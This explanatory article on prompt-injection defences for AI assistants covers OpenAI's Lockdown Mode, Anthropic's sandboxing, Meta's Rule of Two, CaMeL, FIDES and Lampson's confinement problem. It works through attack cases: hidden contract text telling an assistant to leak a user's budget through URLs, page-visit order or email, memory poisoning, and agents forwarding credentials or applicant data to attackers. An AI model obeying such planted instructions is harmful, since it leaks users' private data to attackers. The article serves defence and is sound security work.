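Protection in a managed workspace therefore depends heavily on the administrator's choices. If Maria's employer put her in a Lockdown Mode role but let that role read and send email, an attacker could still steal her appointment date, because the role would allow every action the theft requires. An approval request might stop the theft if Maria read the request carefully.

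### How OpenAI ranks app actions

OpenAI gives administrators a risk ranking to help them choose. The ranking depends on whether the organisation trusts the app and who can see the effects of a write action. OpenAI currently rates nothing as low risk.

| Action | OpenAI's rating | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | Do not enable it |
| Writing through a trusted app when many people, or unknown people, may see the effect | High | Avoid it unless an attacker cannot see the effect |
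| Writing through a trusted app when few people can see the effect | Medium | Enable it only if those people are all trustworthy |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium | Use it with caution, because it can supply sensitive data |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | Use it with caution; it makes fewer live requests but can still expose data |

An attacker who wants to steal data through an app needs somewhere to collect it. Suppose ChatGPT can post comments in a company's project tracker, and outside contractors can read some of the projects. Planted text could get ChatGPT to copy a confidential figure into a comment on one of those projects. A hostile contractor could then read the figure, even if the tracker is well made and its operator is honest. This is why OpenAI asks administrators to consider who can see the changes ChatGPT makes in an app, as well as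 who operates the app.

A read action in a trusted app leaves no such comment behind, so OpenAI considers it a less dangerous route for data theft. It can still bring confidential material into the conversation, and ChatGPT might then pass that material to another app. An administrator therefore has to consider all the actions in a role together. Reading the company's file store and writing to the project tracker may each seem acceptable, but together they let ChatGPT copy a confidential file into the tracker, where contractors can read it.

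Reading through an untrusted app carries a further risk because ChatGPT has to send the app a query to search it, and the app's operator can record that query. The rating makes sense for that reason alone, even if the app changes nothing. OpenAI also warns that it does not verify custom apps, which organisations add themselves.

It can be hard to judge who will see the effect of a write action. In PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, the message that leaked files went only to the user's own account, so an administrator who considered only the recipient would have put this action in the safer group.

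### A poisoned contract

Suppose Maria wants to rent a shop. She tells ChatGPT that she can pay at most €2,400 a month, uploads the landlord's draft contract and asks which clauses to challenge. The landlord has hidden a paragraph in the contract with instructions for any assistant reviewing it to send the tenant's upper limit to his website.

The model may well ignore the paragraph. If it follows it, it could try to send the figure in several ways. The table assumes that Maria has a personal account with a mail app connected.

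| Attempted exit | Lockdown Mode off | Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Load an image with the figure in its address | Safe Url should stop the request or warn Maria, because the address is new | The mode blocks images from the web |
| Open indexed pages on the landlord's site in an order that spells out the figure | Safe Url allows the visits, and the landlord can read the figure from his server's log | ChatGPT reads stored copies, so the log records no visits |
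| Visit the site during deep research | Safe Url checks the address, but the landlord can still learn from the choice of pages | Deep research is off |
| Fill in a form on the site in agent mode | This may succeed if Maria is using agent mode for the task | Agent mode is off |
| Contact the site from code in Canvas | Maria has to approve network access | Maria cannot approve it |
| Download a file with the figure in its address | The figure leaves if the address passes ChatGPT's checks | ChatGPT cannot download the file |
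| Email the landlord through the mail app | ChatGPT may ask Maria first, depending on her settings | The mode blocks live access to the mail app |

With the mode off, the landlord could learn the figure from two visits to a site with 36 indexed pages. Two visits can distinguish 1,296 figures, more than enough for a monthly rent in steps of €50.

In a managed workspace where Maria's role allowed the mail app to send messages, ChatGPT could still email the figure to the landlord, even with Lockdown Mode on.

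ChatGPT can still read the hidden paragraph in Lockdown Mode. The landlord could use the paragraph to make ChatGPT describe an unfair clause as standard, which might cost Maria more than revealing her limit. He could also have ChatGPT offer her a link with her limit in its address. If she clicked it, her own browser would send the request, and OpenAI's list of restricted features does not include links that a user clicks.

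Maria might also turn the mode off halfway through, perhaps to check current local rents. The contract and her limit would still be in the conversation, and ChatGPT could again try the routes that the mode had closed. She would be safer looking up rents in a new chat without the contract, as long as ChatGPT had not saved her limit or the planted instructions to its memory.

### Elevated Risk labels

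Alongside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for certain features to warn users that the features' network access creates risks the industry has not fully solved. The label does not switch anything off, so it does not protect users who go on to use the feature.

OpenAI already had warnings on some features and introduced the label to make them consistent across ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, which it planned to shut down on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's example is the network settings in Codex, where a developer can let the agent use the internet, perhaps to look up documentation. The label beside the switch explains what will change, which risks this may introduce and when such access is appropriate.

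On the same screen, the developer can limit Codex to an allowlist of domains and restrict the types of web request it may make. Restricting request types can prevent Codex from submitting forms, but not from leaking data through web addresses. The allowlist is therefore the more important restriction, though it has the same weaknesses as other allowlists.

OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use, and it may add labels to other features. It has not published a threshold for removing a label, such as a maximum attack success rate. A label's removal will therefore mean that OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable for most people, but that risk may still be too high for someone who needs Lockdown Mode.

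Lockdown Mode does not change the Codex agent's network access, so a developer who has turned on the mode in ChatGPT still has to read the warning label in Codex and restrict the agent's access separately.

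## How else can an assistant's outside access be limited?

Suppose Maria asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to find an invoice and send it to her accountant. In Lockdown Mode on a personal account, ChatGPT could do neither, because the mode blocks live access to the mailbox. Some companies have designed more selective controls, meant to allow Maria's request but block a stranger's. These controls confine the assistant's software to a closed environment, limit which abilities it may combine in one session, or track each piece of data and check where it is going.

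In this example, a printing firm has emailed Maria the invoice. A stranger has also sent her a message with planted instructions for any assistant reading it to send the invoice to the stranger.

### Isolation and network limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company confines its web, programming and desktop products. Anthropic trains Claude to resist planted instructions but does not rely on this alone. In a test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts.

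When Claude runs code in the claude.ai web chat, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's own computer. Claude Code, the programming agent, works directly on the developer's machine. At first it asked for approval before every command, file change or network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude can read files but write only in the project folder, and has no network access by default. Claude can do most of its work there without asking, which cut approval requests by 84 percent.

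Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach few of the user's files outside the folder the user has selected. Passwords and other credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so planted text cannot make the code steal them. Anthropic chose this stronger barrier because it did not expect office workers to judge whether a technical command is safe. But the barrier also prevents the employer's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards but can't watch the agent work live.

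In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work and asked the employee to run it in Claude Code. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, Claude had no reason to treat the instruction as an outsider's. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the theft.

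The limits also have to be in place before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the developer had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings could contain a command. Anthropic now makes the program wait for the developer to decide whether to trust the project.

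Even a closed environment needs some outside connections. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers, and an attacker could use that permission to upload a user's files to another Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now calls it a "capability grant", because allowing access to a domain allows the use of everything the domain offers.

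Anthropic fixed this with a *proxy*, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine and forwards a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the access token issued to that machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

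Maria's mail service presents the same difficulty. To send her invoice, the assistant must be able to contact the service, which delivers mail to any address. Isolation would stop code in the sandbox from sending the invoice straight to the stranger's server, but the assistant could still email it to the stranger through the mail app. Anthropic says that the virtual machine limits what Claude can reach only until the user adds connectors, and that a theft through a connected tool appears in the log as a successful, authorized call. Protecting the invoice therefore requires a rule that checks the recipient.

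### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for deciding when an agent needs such a rule. It lists three risky properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these three. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. A new session starts with an empty context, so planted text from the old one is gone.

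Meta based the rule partly on the lethal trifecta. The main difference is that property C includes actions such as deleting a file or booking a flight, so the rule covers some kinds of damage besides theft.

Maria's request needs all three properties, since the assistant must read mail from outsiders (A), search a private mailbox (B) and send a message (C). Meta's example is a similar assistant called Email-Bot, from which it removes one property at a time. Without A, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders. This blocks the stranger's text, but it also blocks the invoice unless Maria has put the printing firm on her list. Without B, the bot has no access to real mail, so the stranger can't steal any, but the bot can't send the invoice either. Without C, the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or must show a person each draft before sending it. This last version suits Maria best,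 because if her accountant is on the list of trusted recipients, the bot can send the invoice without asking her but can't send anything to the stranger.

An agent's access may also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to any private data, then permanently gives up outside communication before opening internal systems. Planted text from the web may still be in the conversation, but the agent can no longer send data out.

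Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because it interrupts them. With a list of trusted recipients, the assistant can write to Maria's accountant without asking her, but it still needs her approval for the first message to somebody new.

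The rule can also make an agent sound safer than it is. Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of the article. But an agent with no private data can still send spam if it reads hostile text and can post messages. In the article itself, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe results of prompt injection, and warns that the agent may still give false answers or have more access than it needs.

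It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has a given property. Meta describes a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. To remove property C, the developer makes it ask the user before every booking and lets it open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed. ZombieAgent and the coffee-shop attack on Claude both used ready-made links to get data past similar restrictions. A developer could therefore count two properties in an agent that has all three.

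Meta's test is most useful for deciding what to connect to an agent. However, it applies to the whole session, so one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards, even actions unrelated to that email.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Information-flow control*, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, applies the same reasoning to each piece of data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps, which would apply to Maria's mail as follows.

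1. Software labels the data when a tool fetches it. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another lists the people who may read the data. Both emails come from outsiders, so both are untrusted. The permitted readers of the invoice are Maria and the printer, and those of the stranger's message are Maria and the stranger.
2. Anything derived from the data inherits its labels. A text based on both emails is untrusted, because at least one source is. Only someone who may read both emails may read the result: {Maria, printer} ∩ {Maria, stranger} = {Maria}.
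3. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the rule for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules. The agent may take a *consequential action*, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

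If the assistant reads the planted text and tries to send the stranger the invoice, both rules block it. The first applies because untrusted text has influenced the decision, and the second because the stranger is not one of the invoice's permitted readers. But the accountant isn't one of them either, so the second rule alone would also block what Maria asked for.

A sample policy from Microsoft for posting messages in Teams handles such cases. If nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send, the software allows the message, even to a new reader, because the user must have intended it. Otherwise, it asks the user unless every recipient is already allowed to read the contents. If the model reads Maria's mail to find the invoice, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software has to ask her. The software can avoid asking only if the model that decides what to do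 never sees the emails.

### CaMeL and FIDES

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model plans the task and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this division. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. With Maria's request, it could go like this:

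1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches the mailbox, asks the quarantined model which message contains the invoice, looks up the accountant in Maria's contacts and sends the invoice to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
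3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the planted text, and picks out the invoice.
4. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks where the recipient's address came from. The address came from Maria's own contacts, which she trusts, so the invoice goes out.

The planted text reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send mail. It also arrives too late to add a step to the program.

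The stranger can still try to make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, a weakness the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's original design. If the program had to get the accountant's address from an old email, planted text could make the model return the stranger's address instead, and the program would send him the invoice even though its plan was correct. CaMeL records that the address came from untrusted text, so the interpreter can require Maria's approval before sending.

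A false invoice is harder to stop. The stranger could attach one with his own bank details and get the quarantined model to select it as the one Maria wants. CaMeL would then send it to her accountant, who might pay it. No private data would leak, and the recipient would be correct. A stricter policy could also require the message's contents to come from a trusted source, but that would block most genuine invoices.

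FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses the same two roles but plans one step at a time. It hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the planning model's context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can choose to read hidden data, but it can then no longer take certain actions. It can also ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. If Maria wanted the invoice sent only if it was overdue, the planning model could ask whether it was overdue and allow only a yes or no. An attacker can't fit instructions into that answer, though he could still cause it to be wrong.

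These designs have limits. Costa and colleagues guarantee that private data does not flow directly into a message that the wrong person can read, but they do not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions, which is how the leaks through page visits work. The designs also rely on the labels being correct and the user's own request being trustworthy, so they would not have stopped the theft in Anthropic's internal test if the employee's rules had allowed the transfer. CaMeL's creators add that someone has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

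### What the labels cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings, with planted instructions in some of the data. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its rules, none did. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that no real attack had succeeded.)

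They also measured how many tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The middle column is for an ordinary agent that has labels and rules but does not hide untrusted text from its planning model.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
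| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than the agent in the middle column. But it completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84 percent with no defence, a loss users would notice every day.

Some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names or looked at untrusted data unnecessarily. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, openly accepts this kind of loss and proposes designs that deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks (Willison, 2025).

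Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from this kind of system at up to 30 percent, citing both CaMeL and FIDES. Later tests of CaMeL with newer models also found a substantial loss.

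Other researchers restrict the agent's privileges without dividing the work between two models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result in which one such system, Progent, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

### The successors of 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that some tasks fail because the planning model isn't given the rules. It proposes an action that the software blocks, even though another plan would have worked. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by giving the model the rules that apply to each tool and requiring it to justify any look at hidden data.

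The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without asking a person for anything. The undefended agent needs no approvals because no rules restrict its actions.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, the protection no longer reduced the number of tasks completed. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES, so a model must be fairly capable to benefit from knowing the rules. When the researchers allowed one approval per task, PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 completed 79.5 percent of tasks. It needed about 7 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, compared with 52 for an agent that asks before every consequential action.

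PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. Suppose Maria wants the assistant to make ten payments listed in the printing firm's email. An agent that treats the email as untrusted would need her approval ten times. PRUDENTIA can prompt her once to confirm that she trusts the email, then make all the payments. But if she vouches for a message that contains planted text, the software treats that text as trusted too.

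PRUDENTIA's protection takes more computing. On GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, four to ten times as much as an ordinary agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites. Planted text diverted the undefended agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written. Maria's invoice is harder because the assistant has to rely on somebody's text to determine which message to send.

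*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier check to CaMeL. CaMeL checks each action just before carrying it out, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT translates the whole program into a model of its possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. One rule forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address comes from an untrusted source. Under a similar rule for email, CaMeLoT would reject a plan to look for the accountant's address in Maria's mail, and would do so before the assistant opened any messages. It then shows which path breaks the rule, and the planning model tries again, perhaps using Maria's contacts instead. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. It also can't check rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular email, until the program runs.

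Many newer assistants consist of several agents that give each other tasks, which creates a gap in CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained planted text, and returned the contents. The coordinating agent put a summary into its instructions for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The same could happen to Maria if one agent searched her mail and another sent the invoice.

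Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The researchers did not turn on any rules about who may read which data, so the tests measured only whether an attacker could add or change actions.

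On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with no defence, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points. Stronger models therefore lose less here too, but the loss did not disappear as it did for PRUDENTIA with GPT-5. The two results come from different tasks and different designs, so they don't show which system is better.

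Stronger models also make it harder to measure the benefit of a defence. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, whereas 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due more to the attacks in the test than to GPT-5.5 itself, since attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in other tests.

### Settings in other companies' assistants

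Microsoft has begun adding labels to products for developers. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public, which can leave a gap in the protection. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, also has experimental support, which covers selected tools from GitHub's own server but does not yet work with other companies' servers.

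Maria could not turn on either feature in an ordinary chat assistant. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot can restrict particular routes for data theft, for example by blocking SharePoint downloads, as PromptArmor suggests for Copilot Cowork.

In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, users choose which folder Claude can see. The folder can be read-only, or writable with or without permission to delete. Administrators of company accounts can limit which folders employees share and which local tool servers (programs that connect Claude to other software) they use. Folder limits don't apply to an invoice that Claude reads through a mail connector. The simplest protection in that case is to leave the mailbox unconnected, but then Claude can't carry out a request that requires reading the invoice from it.

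Google's main published protections for Gemini block outside images and check links with Safe Browsing. They work automatically for every user, but they leave ordinary web access on.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses one setting to turn off several routes by which data can leave. Anthropic's May article and Microsoft's articles on labels describe no equivalent switch, but these are engineering articles that do not list every product setting. Anyone who relies on separate controls has to know which features can send data out and restrict each one.

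## What does a lockdown leave unprotected?

OpenAI chooses which features Lockdown Mode restricts, which saves users much of this work. It still warns that data may leave through apps that someone has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or techniques discovered later. Planted text can also do harm without sending anything out, and the mode was not designed to prevent that.

### Harm that needs no exit

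In the example of the poisoned contract, a false answer about a clause could cost Maria money without any data leaving the conversation. A false answer can also lead to data theft. For example, Maria might read in ChatGPT's answer that the landlord will only discuss the clauses once she has confirmed her budget on his website. If she believes it and fills in the form, she sends him the figure from her own browser, which the mode does not restrict.

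On 29 May 2026, the security news site The Hacker News reported an attack called ChatGPhish, in which text planted in a web page turns ChatGPT's summary of that page into a phishing message. Cached browsing alone would not remove the planted text, because a stored copy of the page contains it too. The mode still makes the attacker's job harder. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak needed only an ordinary request from the victim, but here the attacker has to persuade Maria to send her own data, and she may notice that something is wrong.

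### False memories

Text planted in a document can probably also add false entries to ChatGPT's memory while Lockdown Mode is on. The attack only requires ChatGPT to read the document with its memory feature on, and Lockdown Mode doesn't change file uploads or memory. There appears to be no published test of this attack in Lockdown Mode.

The weakness is old. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* examined how attackers could plant memories through connected apps, uploaded images and web pages. Uploads and stored web pages can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* then showed that a planted memory could stop ChatGPT from working in every new chat until the user deleted that memory. OpenAI had classed the problem as a "model safety issue" rather than a security issue.

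*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such planting works. The researchers added text to documents such as news articles, court filings and program code, meant to make the assistant save a false fact about its user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8 percent of 500 tests about the user's preferences and beliefs, and in 91.5 percent of 200 tests about how the assistant should act. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 64.2 and 6.5 percent.

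The researchers also tried 25 attacks in the live ChatGPT product, which was running GPT-5.4, and 24 of them planted the memory. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the product was vulnerable but doesn't give a success rate for new attacks.

A planted memory usually has no effect until a later chat makes it relevant. In tests of memories about preferences and beliefs, a poisoned document planted a memory that changed an answer in a new chat on a related subject 41 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the new chat was on an unrelated subject, this happened at most 1 percent of the time. A separate model chose which memories to load in these tests, whereas ChatGPT loads all of them, so its rates may differ.

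This delay matters for Lockdown Mode because users can turn the mode off for a single chat. One of the researchers' examples is a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. ChatGPT could save it in a locked chat, where the upload would fail, and act on it weeks later in an unlocked one. Memories designed to steal data were among the harder ones to plant, but successes were not rare on some models.

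Deleting the false entry may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one poisoned tool result and then a series of ordinary tasks, each in a fresh session. Planted instructions affected later sessions in all five open-source memory systems they tested. Sometimes the original entry stayed in memory. In other cases the agent followed it and then saved a record of what it had done, which created a second entry with the same instruction. An agent tricked into forwarding one invoice to an attacker may forward every later invoice too if it has stored the instruction as a preference.

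Businesses already plant memories in assistants to advertise themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. The companies put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the assistant with a request already filled in. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, some of them in health and finance. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Lockdown Mode isn't designed to stop these requests, because they arrive as the user's own messages and send nothing to an outsider.

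### Routes left open by choice

An administrator who permits a write action may create a way for data to leak, as with the project tracker that outside contractors could read. ChatGPT writes the data to a service the company trusts, and the attacker later reads it there through an ordinary account, so both connections look normal to the company's network monitoring.

Suppose Maria's employer lets ChatGPT create calendar entries, and a client can see her calendar. Planted text in the client's email could make ChatGPT put a confidential price in the title of an appointment. If the client sees only when Maria is free or busy, each entry reveals much less, but the client still learns something from the hours taken. Removing the entry helps only if nobody has seen it yet. The administrator may have approved the action when only colleagues could see the calendar, before Maria shared it with the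 client.

The mode does not cover Codex or any chat in which the user has switched it off. If a user turns the mode on and off, the order of events matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a similar switch mathematically. It models an agent that follows a plan fixed in advance, with software that allows or refuses each tool call. It compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and software, but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if an injection never lets an attacker distinguish two values of the user's data that the attacker could not also distinguish with the reference agent. This standard accepts intended disclosures, such as an assistant sending Maria's free hours to anyone who requests a meeting.

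Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. The proof, which he checked by computer, assumes among other things that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees the messages but not their timing.

He also compared three points at which the agent's plan could lock its sending tool. If the agent locks the tool after reading an email and then a secret, text planted in the email can make the agent send the secret before the lock takes effect. Locking it between the two reads still exposes whatever the agent already had in memory. Only locking it before the first untrusted read prevents both leaks.

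The proof does not apply directly to ChatGPT, which chooses tool calls as it goes, but the reasoning about order does. If Maria opens a stranger's page and then turns on Lockdown Mode, the planted text has already had a chance to affect ChatGPT. If she turns the mode off halfway through a chat to check local rents, she breaks the condition that the software never gives the tools back. Dongol adds that even a new session does not restore the guarantee if the agent's memory persists between sessions.

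### The flaw fixed in September 2026

Software flaws can let data out even when a lockdown is on. Check Point reported a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let data leave a conversation despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, and the details became public on 5 November, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers. A week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, described a different flaw in the same component.

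The attack did not need to switch the restricted features back on, because it used a path around them. A model that resists 99 percent of attacks fails occasionally, and repeated tests will show roughly how often. By contrast, an overlooked path may cause no harm for months, but once an attacker finds it, the software will let data through every time the attack reaches it. A repair then closes the path for every user at once, which training has not yet done for prompt injection.

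### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known about this difficulty for half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer would have evidence if the program gave wrong results, but would usually see no sign if it passed the data to the program's owner. The *confinement problem* is how to run any program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller.

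In a chat assistant, the attacker takes the place of the program's owner. The attacker may control the model for a while by planting text, despite not having written the model.

A program that could never call any other program could not leak data, but it could hardly do anything useful either. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call others if they were confined too, or if the customer trusted them not to leak data or help others leak it. In EchoLeak, Microsoft trusted its Teams preview service, but attackers could use it to leak data.

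Designers of trusted software must list and block every channel through which data could leak. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. He sorted the ones he could think of into three classes, which also apply to chat assistants.

| Class of channel | Lampson's example | In a chat assistant | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
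| Storage, which one program writes and another reads | A temporary file that the program's owner can open | A calendar entry or document that an outsider can see | The mode blocks write actions that conflict with its protections on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces |
| Legitimate, which the program needs for its work | The bill for the service | A web address or a query to an app | ChatGPT browses stored pages, but apps that an administrator enables still receive queries |
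| Covert, which nobody meant to carry information | The program's effect on the speed of the computer | Name lookups from the sandbox, or the timing of page visits | Stored pages hide the visits from a site's owner; other channels depend on how OpenAI built each feature |

*The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published by Check Point Research in September 2026, describes another hidden channel, which passed commands between separate ChatGPT accounts. A shared clipboard would be a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Such a channel need not send a request to an outside website, so a rule about those websites might not cover it.

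Lampson's paper also describes a leak that works because the owner of a file can detect when the confined program is reading it. His remedy is to give the program a copy, so that the owner cannot tell that anyone is reading. OpenAI's cached browsing applies the same remedy to web pages.

Lockdown Mode does not follow the first rule Lampson stated, that a confined program must be memoryless. A program that remembers can collect data during one call and hand it over during a later one. Lampson considered the rule easy to enforce in the systems of his day, but users want ChatGPT to remember them.

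Covert channels are the hardest to close. Dongol gives an example in which the software lets an agent send only a reply whose exact wording the user has approved. Planted text makes the agent try to send a secret instead, and the software blocks it unless it is identical to the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but the reply goes out one step early when the two are identical, so an attacker who can time it learns that they match. Lampson suggested preventing such leaks by controlling everything the program feeds into a covert channel, for example by slowing the program down. Because this may be inefficient, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a more efficient alternative, which is what a cap on page visits does.

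His model allowed the program to tell its caller anything, since the data belonged to the caller. He did not consider that the program could persuade the caller to pass the data on, a route that matters for chat assistants.

### A fixed switch or a model that can refuse

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode mainly because its restrictions do not depend on an AI system that a sufficiently devious attack could subvert. Good evidence supports this preference. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences. Rahman and Kim found what they call a "wording arms race". An instruction to keep a secret confidential "in any form" cut one leak rate from 31.9 percent to zero, but with an instruction that only named particular behaviours to avoid, the rate was 48.8 percent.

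OpenAI's switch has the same weakness as the narrower instruction because it protects only the exits its designers listed, as the September flaw showed. Blocking all outgoing traffic except for a few allowed exceptions would remove the need to foresee every exit, but the rule would have to apply at a point that all traffic passes through. Dongol's proof likewise assumes that the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the controlling software, and that showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can observe. Such assumptions can fail in many places in a large product with a website, desktop and phone apps, shared chats and connected services.

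Still, the reply is a weaker argument for relying on the model than it seems. Lockdown Mode does not make the model easier to fool, so an attacker still has to get past the model's training and then find a working exit for the data. An exit missing from OpenAI's list would usually be open with the mode off too. The mode could leave users worse off mainly by giving them false confidence, so that they upload documents they would otherwise have kept out of ChatGPT. For the exits the mode does cover, a fixed rule protects better than the model's training.

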